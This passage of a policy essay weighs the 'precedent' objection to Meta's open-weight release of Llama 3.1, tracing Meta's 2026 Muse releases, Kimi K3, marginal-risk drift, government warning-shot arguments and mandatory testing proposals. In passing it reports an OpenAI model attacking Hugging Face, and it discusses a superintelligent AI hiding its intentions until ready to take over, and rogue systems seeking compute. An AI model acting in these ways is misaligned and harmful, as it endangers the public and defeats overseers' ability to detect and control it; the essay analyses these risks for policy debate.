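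Andrew Critch, who praised this release but warned about later ones, is closer to Mowshowitz. He could accept that the 405B was safe, that nobody could recall it and that some later model would be too dangerous to publish, and still welcome the release. To disagree with him about Llama 3.1, one has to believe that releasing it would make it harder to withhold the dangerous model later.

In April, Mowshowitz had also discussed a proposal by Critch, which he summarised as making sure society can withstand whatever the released AI systems can do. A first step would be to secure large computing centres, so that a rogue system or its owner could not get enough computing power to cause a disaster. Mowshowitz thought this would be harder than not releasing the model, because it would require most of the same controls, plus closer surveillance of what people did with their copies.

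The most awkward objection comes from Mowshowitz himself, who saw some value in discovering any danger early. He wrote in April that if things went badly with a 4-level model, people would have time to adjust "and not do this again". He was assuming that people could stop after a bad experience, but his precedent argument depends on the premise that each release makes stopping harder.

The two ideas are compatible if harmful releases make people more cautious and harmless ones make them more complacent. In that case the experiment is useful only if somebody is ready to act on a bad result, which is another reason for a stopping rule. A good result is less useful than it looks, because it shows only that one generation of models is manageable, and people may take it as evidence about the next.

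By 2026 Mowshowitz had become less confident that people would react in time. He still expects smaller disasters, caused by deliberate misuse, to come before any complete loss of control, unless the danger arrives very suddenly. But he thinks people probably won't respond seriously until something catastrophic happens or somebody is badly hurt. He bases this partly on how people reacted when an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, the website where developers share open models.

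### How large the precedent effect has to be

Whether releasing a harmless model is a mistake can depend on the size of the precedent effect. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Mowshowitz's, that the release brings a benefit of 1 and a later catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000. If the release raises the probability of that catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.002 × 1,000 = 2, which exceeds the benefit, so the release is a mistake. If it raises the probability by only 0.05 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.5, and the release is worthwhile.

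Releasing the harmless model breaks even if it raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Publishing a dangerous model does not always lead to catastrophe, so the chance of a dangerous release would have to rise by more than that. If one dangerous release in ten led to catastrophe, the chance would have to rise by one percentage point before the expected harm outweighed the benefits.

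This helps the objection, because its defenders need to show only that a harmless release makes a disaster slightly more likely, not that it will probably lead to one. But it also makes the calculation easy to abuse, because anyone can outweigh a modest, certain benefit by imagining a large enough catastrophe and attaching a small probability to it. A harmless release may also leave the probability of disaster unchanged, or lower it, if people learn from early releases and become more careful.

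The calculation also explains why Mowshowitz cared so much about a stopping rule. Meta could have released the 405B, with all its benefits, and also announced a threshold for withholding later models, and it would have given up almost nothing. The announcement would have been worth making if it made a dangerous release even slightly less likely. It is much less clear whether Meta should have withheld the 405B if there was to be no such rule. That depends on how much releasing it changed the probability of a later dangerous release, which nobody has measured.

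## Whether a norm of open release can be reversed

No one can observe what would have happened if Meta had not released Llama 3.1. But Meta's later decisions test one part of the precedent objection, the claim that the company would find it hard to stop releasing models openly. Less than two years after Zuckerberg's letter, Meta held back a new model.

### Meta's releases since 2025

On 8 April 2026 Meta announced a new model in *Introducing Muse Spark* and kept the weights private. Zuckerberg had prepared for this in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened.

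In August Meta resumed open releases, in a limited way. On the same day as Zuckerberg's essay on the balance of power, it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Meta did so on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the release was version 1.2. By then Meta had two newer and stronger models.

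| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided at launch |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | Open |

Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. The gap between the models Meta sells and those it gives away is large. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, while Muse Spark Open trails at least two Chinese open models.

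Releasing Llama 3.1 did not lock Meta into publishing its best model, since Muse Wonder is closed. The habit of open release was easier to break than Mowshowitz feared, at least for the company that started it.

It is less clear that Meta would stop releasing weights for safety reasons. Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024 that publishing would be a harder decision if the model itself became the product. It now has, since Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) offers the model to developers through a paid service and promises it to subscribers first. Meta has shown that it can stop releasing weights when it has a commercial reason to, but it has not yet faced a dangerous model that it had a strong commercial reason to publish.

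Meta has also moved closer to the stopping rule Mowshowitz wanted. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model met the release thresholds in a company framework, but doesn't give those thresholds. Meta gave the open version extra safety training, which users can presumably undo, since the announcement recommends software for training the model further and explains how to run it at home on two Apple desktop computers.

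### Four ways the norm could harden

Even if one company can change its policy, an industry-wide norm may be harder to undo. Open releases could entrench the norm by making users dependent on them, putting pressure on rivals, making the next release look safer, or shaping the law. Mowshowitz made the point about rivals in 2024, as part of his original case. In 2026 he also described the arguments from marginal risk and the legal exemptions, but did not tie them to the precedent objection. He did not rely on the point about dependence, which extends his argument.

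Lambert reports that demand for open models is accelerating, that the companies hosting them are growing quickly, and that many businesses want to own the AI they use. The hosting companies have a direct interest in further releases. Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI all host Muse Spark Open and signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of 24 July that Microsoft published. More than 200 other companies and organisations also signed, including Lambert's newsletter.

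The signatories begin with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose work now supports most of the internet, and argue that the United States faces a similar choice with AI. They admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on demonstrated harms.

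The letter shows that open models have many supporters, but it commits its signatories to very little. OpenAI and Google signed it and still keep their best models closed. Mowshowitz dismisses the signatures as a way for companies to look good without giving anything up. Dependence on open models is also limited, because a firm that has built its product on downloaded weights loses only the upgrade if the developer closes its next model. It can keep using the weights it has.

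Pressure on rivals is easier to see. In October 2026 the American start-up Reflection and the French company Mistral announced scores for their new open models, and Meta released the weights of a stronger model before either company had released its own. Governments now add to the pressure. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had met several labs to discuss how American open models could match Chinese ones. In 2024 Mowshowitz had worried that Meta would make its competitors hurry. Two years later, Chinese developers led in open models, and Meta was among those trying to catch up.

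The third mechanism works through marginal risk, because each release makes the next look safer. Suppose every developer follows the rule that a release may add no more than 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, given the models already public. Ten successive models that each add 0.9 points would all pass, and together they would add 9. If someone had published the tenth model first, it would have failed. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

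The drift occurs even though nobody in this sequence has miscalculated. A fixed capability limit avoids it, but only if the other developers respect the limit too.

The same reasoning can loosen the restrictions on closed models. In *On Kimi K3*, a July 2026 post about a new Chinese model, Mowshowitz discusses reports that the model did a defensive security task that two leading American models refused. By his account, the investor David Sacks responded by concluding that American models should be willing to do anything the Chinese one can. Mowshowitz sums up this attitude as "genie is out of the bottle, so release the bigger genie".

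Lawmakers can entrench open release by exempting open models from rules, as the AI Kill Switch Act would. Such an exemption could become hard to repeal once enough businesses rely on it. Mowshowitz expects supporters of openness to worry anyway that Congress will narrow the exemption later.

The EU's exemption for open-source models is narrower. The AI Act frees them from some documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk, a category that includes frontier releases, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. The law therefore favours less capable open models but does not protect open release at the frontier, which is close to the line Mowshowitz wanted Meta to draw.

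### Kimi K3 and China's reasons for openness

The Chinese model in Mowshowitz's post was Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July, three days after the American letter. By October, Lambert was ranking K3 among the open models ahead of Meta's.

Before K3's weights came out, Mowshowitz estimated a 10% chance that people would regret allowing the release and about a 2% chance that it would prove a rather serious mistake. He had not asked quite the same question about Llama 3.1, but he clearly considered K3 the riskier release. He also saw no sign of safeguards against misuse.

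Mowshowitz does not attribute China's open releases to Meta. He thinks the Chinese government knows its developers are behind, wants the influence and wide adoption that free models bring, and is content to let American labs lead while Chinese ones follow quickly. Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then, gives similar reasons. He suspects that Beijing underestimates how powerful AI will become, and that Chinese companies lack the chips to serve many customers themselves. The companies also know that few people would pay for a Chinese model that trails the best models, though he thinks some companies also believe in openness.

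Alibaba's experience fits this commercial explanation. It tried keeping its models closed, and Mowshowitz believes it went back to open releases because the models weren't good enough to compete with the best closed ones. A developer in that position would want to publish its weights whether or not Meta had done so.

These motives could also disappear. A Chinese company that caught up with the frontier would have something to sell, as Meta does now. Mowshowitz expects the Chinese government to support openness for as long as it can, then clamp down hard as soon as it has to, as it did with Covid. He notes that Xi Jinping backed open models in a July speech but also stressed the need for control. Ball was surprised that the state still allowed releases as capable as K3.

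The Chinese government has not clamped down on open releases so far. Its draft export controls of October 2026 exempt technology that open-source releases have already made public. The exemption helps developers who publish their work, although the government could do little about weights that people abroad had already downloaded. Deciding whether to let a company publish a model that the authorities consider dangerous will be harder. China may find it easier than the United States would to block such a release, because it can order its companies to stop.

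### What Llama 3 contributed

If Chinese developers had their own reasons for openness, Llama 3 probably explains only a small part of the current norm. Meta had been releasing Llama models since February 2023. By July 2024 Alibaba had published Qwen 2, and Mistral released a large model one day after Llama 3.1, too soon to have trained it in response.

Llama 3.1 looked safe on the assumption that other developers would have published similar models anyway. If so, Meta's example can't have changed their behaviour much, which weakens the precedent objection. Mowshowitz can still argue that the release affected Meta's own later choices, or American attitudes to open models.

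Meta has since changed course. American attitudes to open release are harder to assess. The signatories of the July letter appeal to the history of open-source software and never mention Llama, so they could have made the same argument if Meta had kept Llama private. But Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance. Llama was the best-known Western family, and it may well have helped create the businesses that now lobby for openness. Nobody has separated Llama's influence from that of later Chinese models such as DeepSeek's.

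### Waiting for the first serious harm

If governments can reverse the norm when they need to, they have a good reason to wait for evidence. The NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, took this view in a report published a week after Llama 3.1. It advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now and build the ability to monitor them. Officials would collect evidence about the models' capabilities and risks, evaluate it against thresholds, and act if necessary, possibly by restricting access to some weights.

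The NTIA was in effect proposing a stopping rule that the government would apply instead of the developer. Such a rule works best if officials can test a model before its weights are public. Moonshot did not submit K3 for the White House's voluntary 30-day review, and Mowshowitz doubts that the company will comply with Californian or European rules either.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made a more political case for waiting in August 2026. He doubts that open weights will be sustainable in the long run, but does not want AI safety advocates to use their influence to restrict them now. He argues that the public hates paying to prepare for a disaster but is eager to act, or even overreact, once one has begun. He therefore thinks advocates should push for early action only where the first warning would come too late.

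He thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI is such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready, but he thinks criminal hacking is not. If criminals use open models to cause billions of dollars of damage, he expects governments to panic and ban open weights long before the internet collapses. He also relies on closed models having had a lead of about six months over open ones. If the closed models are under control, their developers will have that time to warn people and prepare defences.

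This argument is harder to apply to biological weapons. Alexander points out that most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. He argues that AI will make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. He thinks a government would ban open models as soon as an AI-assisted anthrax campaign killed two people.

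He acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody may attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. To illustrate with invented numbers, if attacks come at random about once a year and the interval lasts six months, the chance of no warning attack is e^(−0.5), or 61%. With four attacks a year, it is e^(−2), or 14%. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which would shorten the wait for a warning, and he thinks hacking alone will get people's attention.

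A warning attack would also have to lead to the right response. Alexander assumes a ban would arrive in time, but a ban would stop only later releases. People would still have every model already published, including any more dangerous than the one used in the first attack.

Mowshowitz warned in July that people may not respond seriously until after a catastrophe. By then, he argues, governments would have to control what people do with the models they already have. At best this would mean a partial "panopticon", with the state watching how people use their computers, and at worst an authoritarian regime. He thinks never releasing the dangerous model would have left everyone much freer.

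This is a strong reply to the idea that restrictions are always the less free option, but it applies only to models that are that dangerous, and Mowshowitz has admitted that he expected the danger too early. Alexander gives weight to what people would lose from an unnecessary ban. He thinks open models could help users avoid depending on a few corporations, and that their defenders deserve a chance to show they can manage the risks.

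Alexander counts the attack on Hugging Face, along with 9/11 and Covid, as a sign that people act after a shock, but the weak reaction to the attack made Mowshowitz more pessimistic. Congress responded with the Kill Switch bill, which does not cover open models. This is not a good test of Alexander's prediction, because a closed model carried out the attack, so lawmakers had no particular reason to restrict open ones.

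Governments may also act before anyone is hurt. Ball writes that the Trump administration once championed open-source AI but now has a "de facto licensing regime" for frontier models. He suspects that if officials keep enforcing it, releasing the weights of a model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos would be difficult. Axios reported, in an article Mowshowitz quotes, that parts of the administration were considering a ban on advanced Chinese models. Mowshowitz and Ball both opposed the idea.

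### Testing without a ban

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also rejected a ban in a statement on the company's website. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and says that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

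Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it could profit from limits on free competitors. Amodei denies that this is his aim, and his proposal would cover Anthropic's own products too. He disagrees with the July letter's claim that wide access helps defenders, especially in biology, where he thinks a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants to settle the question for each model by testing it.

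Alexander finds the statement ambiguous. Amodei supports open models that aren't dangerous, but doesn't say what should happen once open models have the hacking abilities the industry expects. A closed model that fails a test might pass after its developer adds safeguards and monitoring. Mowshowitz believes nothing comparable can make a dangerous open model safe. If so, mandatory testing would amount to a ban on open models above some level of capability. Amodei is more hopeful, and points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separate modules.

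He also accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons, because China would suffer from them too. Without such an agreement, an American testing law could stop Meta from publishing a dangerous model while Moonshot remained free to publish one just as capable.
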